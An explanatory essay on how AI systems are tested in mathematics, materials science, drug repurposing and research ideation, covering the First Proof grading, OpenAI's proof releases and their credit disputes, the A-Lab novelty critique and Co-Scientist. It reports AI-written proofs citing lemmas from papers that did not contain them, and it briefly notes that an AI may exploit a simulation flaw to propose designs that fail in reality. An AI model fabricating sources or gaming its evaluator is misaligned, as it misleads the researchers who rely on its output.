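For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves so that nobody could help the systems along the way. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses" from university teams, which are programs that call an AI model many times and check its work. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 expert referees, who each received modest research funding, graded the 39 resulting solutions in June. The referees knew each system only by an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, which mattered because OpenAI, whose model was being tested, was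 among the donors.

Two or three referees read each solution and chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A proof with an error still passed, with minor revisions, if the referees would trust any mathematician in the field to fix the error without having the correction checked by the referees.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Two more had a solution that might be fixable with a lot of work, and every system failed on the last, a geometry problem. The best system got six or seven right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. One solution, to a problem about equations with random noise, used a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees.

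The pass mark depended only on correctness. Under the rules, a correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. The referees found missing or wrong references in more than half of the 39 solutions. Several solutions to a problem set by Richard Schwartz closely followed his earlier paper without acknowledging it, in places line by line and with the same labels. A journal would probably have immediately rejected such a solution from a person. So "seven out of ten" is a fair count of correctly solved problems, but not of publishable papers.

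Even referees chosen for their knowledge of the exact topic often reached different verdicts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which uses the referee reports to test automatic checkers, drops the weakest system and then keeps only the solutions on which the referees agreed. That leaves 16 of about 29. Some of the disagreements may have been mild, since on one solution a referee asked for minor revisions while another called it essentially flawless.

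The graders' time was far scarcer than computing power. Thirty people met for two days to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, or about one and a half expert days per solution, not counting the editors' work. Each attempt by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12.

The third round, with results on 14 October 2026, added a penalty for wrong proofs, which could score below zero, while a system that gave no answer scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, points out that this scoring takes into account the burden of reading a wrong proof. The table uses the correctness scores from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), where a solution counts as correct if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

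| System | Main model | Problems answered | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Only Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined to answer some of the problems. It gave its readers two wrong proofs and three correct ones, while Astra gave them three wrong and seven correct. Declining is useful only if a system can distinguish its good proofs from its bad ones, and 60 percent of Siege's answers were correct, compared with 70 percent of Astra's. There were too few problems to show much about which system is better at judging its own work. MerLean did worse than the model it was partly built on, so building a larger system around a model doesn't guarantee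 better proofs.

First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. The cost of OpenAI's ten attempts fell from $117 to $36. The comparison is rough because the problems and the scoring had changed. Each of the ten problems now had a correct solution from at least one system. Citations were also much better, but the referees judged them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

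### Why experts miss the errors

Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, said after the first round that it had taught them how difficult the checking can be. He said one sort of mistake would almost make you think, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" A person who uses advanced terms correctly has usually spent years learning the subject, so a referee checking a human's proof can read the easy parts quickly and save attention for the places where a competent author is likely to slip.

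An LLM's proof shows a referee the same signs of competence as a human's, but those signs are a weaker guarantee that the proof is correct. In the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues found that solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes saying only that a key claim follows from "standard arguments". Litt mentioned crucial mistakes deep in a tedious calculation, and citations that overstate a published result. Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, told Johnson that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right".

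In the second round, two solutions to a probability problem rested on a pair of lemmas attributed to published papers that did not contain them. In one case, the referees noted that even a slightly weaker version of a lemma would have proved a conjecture that is still open and probably very hard. The rest of that solution was straightforward and seemed correct, so a referee who trusted the citation would have accepted it, even though its entire difficulty lay in a result that nobody had proved.

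Lean is good at catching this kind of error. An author who formalises such a proof can't simply cite a paper for the lemma, because Lean requires a proof of it or reports it as a gap or an added assumption. Lean also checks every step of a long, dull calculation. Formal checking is therefore most useful where human referees are weakest, provided that a person or an AI system has translated the whole argument.

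### From one open problem to hundreds

The First Proof problems had known answers, which made grading them easier. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by Erdős that had been open since 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

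Outside mathematicians, including Bloom, examined the proof and published their comments alongside it. Noga Alon of Princeton called it a "spectacular solution". This traditional human checking worked well for a single famous problem because experts were eager to read the proof. It also caught a lack of credit that a formal check would have missed. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Wood said that very similar ideas were already in the literature and had not been credited. She said that this omission would be professional malpractice if a person knew of those ideas.

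The result is strong evidence that an AI system can produce an important proof, but weak evidence about how often it does. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and that "in this case" the model produced a proof. Reporting one success from a collection is selective in the same way as reporting the one successful team out of ten in Ioannidis's example, although here readers could check the proof itself.

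In early August, OpenAI published ten more results from Astra, a model it had not yet released, along with Lean proofs. Bloom called them "big news" and ranked them above the unit distance result. The formal proofs removed most of the doubt about whether the arguments were valid. But SiliconANGLE noted that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed. OpenAI put the total computing cost at $2,000. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that this figure leaves out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

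The complaints that followed were about credit. One result improves the best estimate of how tightly equal balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said its central argument came from a paper he had co-written in 2016, and that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised it. Another shows that at least one group, an algebraic structure used to study symmetry, can't be closely approximated by simpler groups in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Yet OpenAI had announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", wording it later changed, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

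Miller believes that OpenAI ignored earlier work deliberately. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought the company's mathematicians had done their best in the paper and blamed its publicity instead. The First Proof results make negligence at least as likely as intent, since the university teams' systems left out citations too. Negligence would not excuse the company, because a person who puts their name to a paper has to find the earlier work, whatever tool wrote the first draft. OpenAI itself said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

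On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. It published results for roughly 9 percent of the about 4,000 problems the model attempted. Only ten of the proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders have little idea how the company chose the 372 problems.

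About 42 percent of the results have a complete Lean proof. One of them concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The 199-page manuscript proves that the function has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them before. The formal statement takes up only nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, and somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the computer check. A specialist who wants to know whether the theorem is true can concentrate on those nine lines, which is much less to read, but this depends on Mathlib already having the right definitions. Where an author has had to write new ones, somebody must read those as well. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

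For the remaining 58 percent, or about 216 problems, people need to read the argument itself. At the First Proof rate of one and a half expert days per solution, that would take more than 300 expert days. The world's mathematicians could conceivably share that work. But many of these solutions are far longer than First Proof's, which had at most 12 pages, and only a handful of people may be able to judge any one of them.

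Some of the manuscripts also depend on each other. A 62-page paper argues that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three papers had a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the conclusion was properly proved would be about 73 percent.

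By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues add that repairs are normal in research at this level. Those 17 proofs are under 5 percent of the 372, but the error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the proofs anyone read carefully in those four days. If people had read only 40 of them closely, 17 flawed ones would be more than 40 percent. A single repaired lemma is even less informative, because it shows that somebody found a mistake but not how many other lemmas were sound or unread. To estimate the rate, experts would have to read a random sample of the manuscripts in full.

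### What mathematicians would still do

Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. In Google DeepMind's essay, he proposes making automated verification standard. He would combine Lean with AI checkers that read ordinary mathematical language, because nobody can yet express all of mathematics formally. The case for using Lean is very good, but the case for AI checkers is weaker, since they may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the proof.

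Automated checking would tell people which proofs are right but would not help people understand them. Luong's colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next. Litt is cheerful about this prospect. He imagines a library that contains every possible proof, so no human could add a new one. He argues that mathematicians who found it would be delighted and would start reading, because their job is to understand things. His own job, he says, "wouldn't even change at all".

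The library in this thought experiment contains only correct proofs, but Litt is much more worried about the present, when wrong ones arrive in large numbers. He said the profession's institutions are not adapting to what is coming. Even if every wrong proof could be filtered out, his argument would depend on what people want from mathematics. Someone who only needs a fact can use a verified theorem without reading the proof, and four other papers in OpenAI's October release already cite the zeta result. But anyone who wants to know why that result is true, or to use the method elsewhere, has to read the 199 pages or find a person who has.

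If AI systems could apply those methods to new problems by themselves, human understanding would no longer be necessary for progress, though people might still value it for its own sake. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, thinks they can't do this yet. He told Johnson that current models are weak at understanding why they are doing something, and that they have no broader agenda of their own.

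The Leiden Declaration, an international statement with more than 2,300 signatories by June 2026, sets out guidelines for using AI in mathematics ethically and transparently. Rodrigo Ochigame, who co-wrote it, expects mathematicians to spend more of their time setting directions, creating techniques and definitions, and judging which ideas are deep. On this view, crediting earlier work is part of doing mathematics properly. It also helps with checking, because a reference lets the reader compare a borrowed step with the original and find somebody who knows the method. ProofCouncil's citations improved in the third round, which suggests that developers can get AI systems to cite more if they make the effort.

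Credit may be harder to protect when the problem is still unpublished. In September, a dispute began over OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. TNW reported one participant's accusations but could not verify them, and OpenAI disputes his account. Whatever happened, a mathematician who discusses unfinished work with a company's model has to trust the company not to use that work.

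Choosing the question is the part of the work these tests cover least. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding new conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving things, but they say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can do this.

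## Laboratory science: candidates that have to be tested

No program like Lean can check a new battery powder or a drug for liver disease. Somebody has to make the powder and measure it, or try the drug on cells, then animals, then patients. Most candidates fail one of these tests.

On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. The same day, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had tried to make 58 compounds in its first 17 days of work. At that pace, it would need about 1,800 years to get through GNoME's list. A laboratory can test so few of these candidates that it matters a great deal which ones it tries first.

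### Testing the best guesses first

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) works out how a laboratory should choose which candidates to test. In its model of prioritised search, each candidate has a predicted probability of success, q, which may come from an AI system or from a chemist's intuition. The researcher tests the candidates one at a time, from the highest q to the lowest. She stops when one succeeds, or when the next candidate's q is so low that the expected gain from testing it is less than the test costs.

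After k tests, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₖ)

Suppose a firm wants a coating that stops steel from rusting in sea water. Success is worth $100,000 and each test costs $5,000, so a candidate is worth testing only if its chance of working is at least 5 percent. The firm has 20 candidates, of which two will work on average, so without a useful ranking each has a 10 percent chance. An AI system then sorts them into four with a 30 percent chance, four with a 10 percent chance, and 12 with about a 3.3 percent chance. The list still contains two good coatings on average.

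| | No useful ranking | Useful ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Tests worth running, at most | 20 | 8 |
| Chance of finding a coating | 88% | 84% |
| Average number of tests | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| Average profit | $44,000 | $67,000 |
| Chance of success with only four tests | 34% | 76% |

The firm with the ranking is slightly less likely to find a coating, because it gives up after eight failures instead of trying all 20. It still does much better overall because it runs far fewer tests. Agrawal and colleagues point out that better predictions can raise the number of tests worth running, by making more candidates look worth trying, or lower it, by ruling out most of the list.

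The last row matters most to a laboratory that is short of time. With only four tests, the ranking more than doubles the chance of success. Suppose the AI system then supplies similar ranked lists for hundreds of other problems, but the laboratory can still run only four tests a month. If it tests only candidates ranked in the top four on their lists, it will average 1.2 successes a month, compared with 0.4 without the rankings. More lists of the same quality would not raise that average. Better predictions would, but only up to four successes a month.

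However, an additional test is now worth much more. Net of its cost, a test of a top-ranked coating brings in $25,000 on average, compared with $5,000 for a random one. This is why Agrawal and colleagues call prediction and testing capacity complements, and warn that the gains from AI may not appear without significant investment in testing.

The speed of each test matters too. If a test takes a year, testing the coatings one at a time would earn an average of $67,000 but take up to eight years. The firm would do better to test the top four at once, for an average profit of $56,000. Testing in parallel wastes money on tests that turn out to be unnecessary, so a laboratory that speeds up its tests enough to run them one at a time can also run fewer of them.

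The basic model rests on two optimistic assumptions, that the predicted probabilities are right and that a positive test is never wrong. If the rust test passes 5 percent of useless coatings, the firm in the example ends its search on a useless coating about 11 percent of the time. Its chance of finding a real one drops from 84 to 78 percent, because it stops looking once a coating passes. The A-Lab's critics found fault with this part of the work, the test that decides whether a candidate has succeeded.

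### Crystals: GNoME and the A-Lab

GNoME predicts whether a crystal is stable, meaning that its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. About 380,000 of the 2.2 million crystals were still stable when the calculation included the new crystals among those compounds. Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023) that other scientists had independently made 736 of the 380,000. This is good evidence that the calculation finds some crystals that can exist, but it covers only 0.2 percent of the stable candidates.

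Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), examined part of the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and many contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which hardly anyone could use. They also objected to the word "materials", because a material must have a function and nobody had shown that these compounds had one. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of crystals that others had made. That evidence supports the compounds' credibility more than their novelty or usefulness.

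The A-Lab was supposed to show that a laboratory could keep up with such predictions. Its first report, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. For each target, a machine-learning model proposed up to five recipes based on published ones for similar materials. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off the powder in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software then compared this pattern with the one expected from the target. If the target made up less than half of the powder, another algorithm identified which intermediate products had hindered the synthesis and proposed a different recipe.

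The mixing and heating worked well, but the problems began with identifying the products. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed all 43 claimed products, including two that the A-Lab's researchers had made with some manual help, and concluded that none was new.

The main problem was disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium occupy the same kind of site at random. The databases behind the A-Lab can't represent a site that is half sodium and half potassium, so they list crystals in which every atom has a fixed place. A computer search may therefore list an ordered version of a known mixed crystal as a new compound. If a laboratory then makes the disordered crystal, its diffraction pattern can look very similar to the predicted one. Leeman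 and colleagues thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds of this kind. In other cases, they thought a mixture of known substances explained the pattern better than the target did.

They also criticised how the software checked its results. It looked for evidence that the target was present, but a chemist who claims a new compound also has to rule out every known compound that could plausibly have formed instead. There are many of these, since the main database of inorganic crystals has around 200,000 entries.

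Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, replied at the time that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and that a person could analyse the patterns better. About two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues conceded part of the criticism in *Author Correction*, saying that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked this work, which confirmed 36 of 40 successes and left four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and claims success on 36 of 57 targets. The copy in the PubMed Central archive still had the claim of 41 novel compounds in a summary line.

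The new count does not refute Leeman and colleagues' claim about novelty, because the two groups count different things. In the corrected paper, a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success, so a powder can be one of the 36 and also be a compound that chemists have known for decades. Some disagreement remains about identification, since Szymanski and colleagues say that none of the 36 patterns can be explained without the target. But 36 successes in 17 days is evidence of fast, competent synthesis and not of 36 discoveries. Correcting the published account of what the powders were took about two years.

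Only 30 percent of the 353 recipes worked, but those based on very similar materials did better, so similarity was a useful guide to what to try. Among the 57 targets, the researchers saw no clear relation between a compound's computed stability and whether they managed to make it. All the targets had already passed a stability screen, so the calculation may still separate hopeless crystals from possible ones. But it may not help a laboratory choose among the possible ones, which is what the laboratory needs when the list has 380,000 entries.

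Of the 17 failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Two of the missing compounds formed after people reground the powders and heated them to higher temperatures, a routine step that the robots couldn't do. If these compounds were new, they would count as missed discoveries, because the predictions were right and the tests ended too early. At least three other failures probably came from errors in the computed energies.

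After the A-Lab, the problem with disorder came up again with Microsoft's MatterGen, which designs crystals to have requested properties. Its release included one laboratory demonstration, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Juelsholt (2025) argued that this was a disordered compound known since the 1970s and already in the training data. Predicting a known compound suggests that the method produces crystals that can exist. But without checking for earlier reports, a laboratory may spend months on a known compound that it believes is new.

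### Drugs and superbugs: Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist, another Google system, uses a team of LLM agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its best-known laboratory test concerned liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat it. He chose two from his own reading and experience, and tested them on live human liver cells along with three that Co-Scientist suggested. Neither of his choices showed a benefit. According to Google DeepMind, two of Co-Scientist's three blocked fibrosis and helped the liver cells regenerate.

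Five drugs are a very small sample. If two of the five work and it makes no difference who picked them, both will be among the AI's three picks 30 percent of the time. Two successes in three tries are also statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent.

People also helped the AI system choose the drugs. PsyPost reports that the team gave it a single prompt, asking how to treat fibrosis by targeting epigenomic mechanisms (chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA). The prompt itself was a substantial hint. Experts then chose the three drugs from 15 highly ranked proposals. The experiment therefore tested an expert's question, an AI system's list and an expert's selection together, and its result can't be credited to any one of them.

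In a separate study, Google's researchers looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts picked five of the 30 highest-ranked proposals, and three of the five killed leukaemia cells. Across the two studies, five of the eight drugs tested worked, which suggests a true success rate between 24 and 92 percent. That is encouraging if only 5 percent of drugs usually succeed in such tests, but unremarkable if half do. Neither study compared Co-Scientist's drugs with a random selection of plausible ones. Killing cancer cells in a dish is also only a first step, because substances that can't be used as medicines, such as bleach, can do it too.

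Google DeepMind's essay gives no count of the other hypotheses scientists have tested with the tool, so readers can't tell how selective these examples are.

The superbug case involved no new experiment. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade finding out how a family of antibiotic-resistance elements spreads between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, it returned five explanations within two days. The first was his own, that the elements acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new hosts. He was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

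Critics say the answer was less hidden than it sounds. Le Page (2025) reported in New Scientist that Co-Scientist had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team about these same elements taking tails from viruses. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. Penadés agreed that the pieces were already in print but said the system had put them together. Le Page also quoted a researcher at the biotech company Alcyomics, who said the liver drugs were all well known to reduce fibrosis.

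These objections cast more doubt on the results' originality than on their usefulness. Finding the right pieces in a large literature is valuable, as with the old solutions to Erdős problems, and an expert with decades of experience had picked two drugs that failed. But if earlier papers had already pointed to the answer, the system was choosing from a small set of good candidates, and a high success rate there would not carry over to harder questions that the literature doesn't address. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) similarly notes that the published hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, were mostly of the simple form "this drug will work for that".

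Google DeepMind suggests that the superbug insight would have saved Penadés's team years, which might be true if the team had spent those years searching for the idea. But Penadés could recognise the right answer at once only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. A team that started with the same five explanations would still have had to test them, perhaps all five if the first was wrong.

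Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, would like such systems to indicate when their answers are uncertain. He points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. A laboratory that follows the prioritised-search model needs a similar score for each hypothesis, because it can't decide when to stop testing if "promising" could mean a 30 percent chance or a 3 percent one. Natarajan says a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole proposal, and it may take an expert to spot it.

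A reader who commented on Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, proposed a cheap way to check whether the rankings are any good. Each time a laboratory tests the top candidates, it should also test two or three from further down the list. After enough experiments, a difference in success rates would show that the ranking predicts results and not just what experts like. The liver study would still have been tiny if it had included three lower-ranked proposals, but a dozen such studies together could settle the question. The extra tests add to a laboratory's costs, and researchers with a long queue will be tempted to skip them.

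### A withdrawn study of scientists and AI

MIT has disowned a preprint that appeared to provide what the other cases lack, a large experiment on AI in a working materials laboratory, so its figures are not evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. It described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. The tool supposedly led to 44 percent more new materials and 39 percent more patent filings.

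In the preprint, Toner-Rodgers claimed that the best scientists had nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained very little. He attributed the difference to judgement, claiming that the best scientists could tell which AI suggestions deserved a test, while the others wasted time on false leads. The leading MIT economists David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, praised the work in the Wall Street Journal. The preprint attracted wide press coverage, and Toner-Rodgers submitted it to a top economics journal.

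The Journal later reported that a computer scientist with experience in materials science had approached Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025 with doubts about the research. They took the matter to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and said the author was no longer at the university. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and from the journal that was considering it. MIT did not publish its findings, citing student privacy, so outsiders don't know exactly what went wrong.

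The preprint itself needed testing, but expert readers wrongly accepted it, a failure that did not require AI to write anything. Economists could judge whether the statistics made sense, but they could not see the data, and few of them would know whether a materials laboratory could produce such results. The doubts came from someone who knew more about the science. The findings also matched what many people already expected, which probably made them less inclined to ask for proof.

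The preprint also contains a theoretical argument, based on the idea of prioritised search and independent of the data, that AI could raise the average quality of candidates while making good and bad ones harder to tell apart. In the rust example, suppose a new AI tool raises every coating's chance of working to 15 percent but makes ranking impossible. The list now contains three good coatings on average instead of two, but with only four tests, the firm's chance of success is 48 percent, down from 76 percent with the ranked list. This could happen in a real laboratory, but the preprint gives no reason to believe it has.

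### Adding laboratory capacity

Google DeepMind argues that governments should spend more on testing. It wants public research bodies to rent out bench space and experimental time to people who need to check computational predictions. It also wants public investment in automated laboratories that researchers can share, as they share America's national laboratories, because few institutions could afford their own. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of such facilities. Google DeepMind has built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it pays some independent scientists to test hypotheses from its agents.

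The company has an interest here, because AI systems that propose hypotheses become more valuable if the public pays for laboratories. But the argument does not depend on who makes it. In the rust example, a useful ranking made each additional test five times as profitable, and Agrawal and colleagues think that better predictions and more testing could each encourage investment in the other. They are particularly hopeful about autonomous laboratories, where a robot tests one candidate and the AI learns from the result before choosing the next. The A-Lab did a simple version of this. It recorded which powders reacted with each other, so it could sometimes predict that a recipe would fail and skip it. This cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80 percent.

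Blekhman is more sceptical. A grant takes 12 to 18 months, approvals for work on patients or animals take many more months, and some mice have to grow old before they show any sign of disease. If reading and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project, he argues, doing them a hundred times faster saves less than 5 percent of the project's total time. His best example is a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. The company got its speed by building its own animal facility, securing approval for its protocols in advance and keeping vets on standby.

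Blekhman's arithmetic is right about faster reading but leaves out the time saved by choosing better candidates to test. In the rust example, the ranking cut the average number of tests from 8.8 to 3.4. If testing takes up 95 percent of a project, that shortens the project by more than half, even if nobody reads any faster. So his argument is strong against claims that AI saves time by writing hypotheses quickly, but much weaker against a system whose first guesses are usually right. There are too few Co-Scientist results to tell how close we are to such a system.

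He is surely right that robots can't remove every delay. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) makes the same point about medicine. After inflation, the cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computers and faster screening. One estimate is $2.6 billion. Clinical trials need volunteers, and AI may make volunteers harder to find by proposing treatments for ever smaller groups of patients. Simulations can weed out bad candidates, but an AI system may exploit a flaw in the simulation and propose a design that fails in reality. A large programme of automated laboratories could therefore produce many more candidate drugs without speeding up clinical trials.

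As in the bread example, more tests without better accuracy would also bring more errors, which for the A-Lab would mean more doubtful diffraction patterns. Leeman and colleagues want reliable automated analysis and better handling of disorder, and it would make sense to fund those before building many copies of the same laboratory. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also expect AI to draw materials scientists into design and leave synthesis short of staff, which grants for robots but not chemists would do little to fix.

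Laboratories can also get more from the tests they already run. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) presents PRISMS, a system that uses comparisons between two designs instead of a numerical prediction for each. Experts often find it easier to judge which of two designs looks better than to say how good either one is. PRISMS combines rankings from several sources and uses the more reliable and expensive ones selectively. The paper reports that PRISMS found more high-performing designs and found them faster. The approach is sensible when measurements are scarce, but comparisons also take expert time. They can't correct a mistake that all the experts share, so a laboratory would still need to test some of the designs the experts ranked low.

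## Research ideas from AI once somebody carries them out

The Co-Scientist studies were too small to show whether the AI system or the scientists had better ideas. Researchers at Stanford University ran a much larger comparison in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. An NLP experiment may need only a computer and a few weeks of work, so the researchers could pay people to carry out dozens of ideas and see how they turned out.

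### Rating the ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 NLP researchers to write one research proposal each on prompting, which means finding better ways to word the instructions given to an LLM. Each writer had ten days and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best proposals.

An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a proposal on the same topic as each human one. It looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic and removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200. It expanded these and ranked them by comparing pairs. An LLM then rewrote all the proposals in the same style. In a small trial, experts trying to tell the human and AI proposals apart did no better than chance.

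79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When Si chose the best AI proposals by hand instead of using the system's ranking, the overall score for AI ideas rose to 5.34.

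The human ideas were not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

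### Carrying out 43 of them

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether these ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it, without being told whether a person or the AI had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and could change details such as the dataset but not the method itself. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, after an average of 103 hours of work. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

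| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 0.004 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas' scores fell only on the overall measure. The small p-values mean that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between the two groups' declines. The evidence supports the conclusion that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it is less certain that they ended up worse than the human ideas. They scored lower on all four measures, but with 43 projects none of these final differences is significant. Some become significant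 if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent.

Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of a finished project could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, cost too much to run, or had no proper comparison. But the human ideas faced the same scrutiny and mostly kept their scores, so reviewers must have overrated the AI proposals.

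One reason for the drop was that the AI was bad at judging which studies were practical. It tended to propose large studies with native speakers or other human judges, which made a proposal exciting. In six of the AI projects, and none of the human ones, the researchers replaced such a study with automatic scoring. This accounts for only a small part of the drop, because the result held when Si and colleagues left those six projects out.

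Chance may explain some of the rest. The AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the original study. The human ideas they carried out had scored 4.83, slightly below the human average of 5.10. With ratings this noisy, unusually high or low scores tend to move back toward the average the next time. But even if these differences were entirely luck, they would account for less than half of the 1.8-point gap between the two groups' changes in effectiveness.

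Reviewing a proposal took an expert about half an hour, and carrying it out took about 200 times as long. In the rust example, a quick ranking like this was very useful because it put the good candidates first. Here, the scores proposals received before the work was done were mostly only weakly related to the scores the finished projects received. For AI ideas, the more exciting a proposal had seemed, the less exciting the finished project tended to be. A laboratory that picked AI ideas by how exciting they sounded might do no better than one that picked at random.

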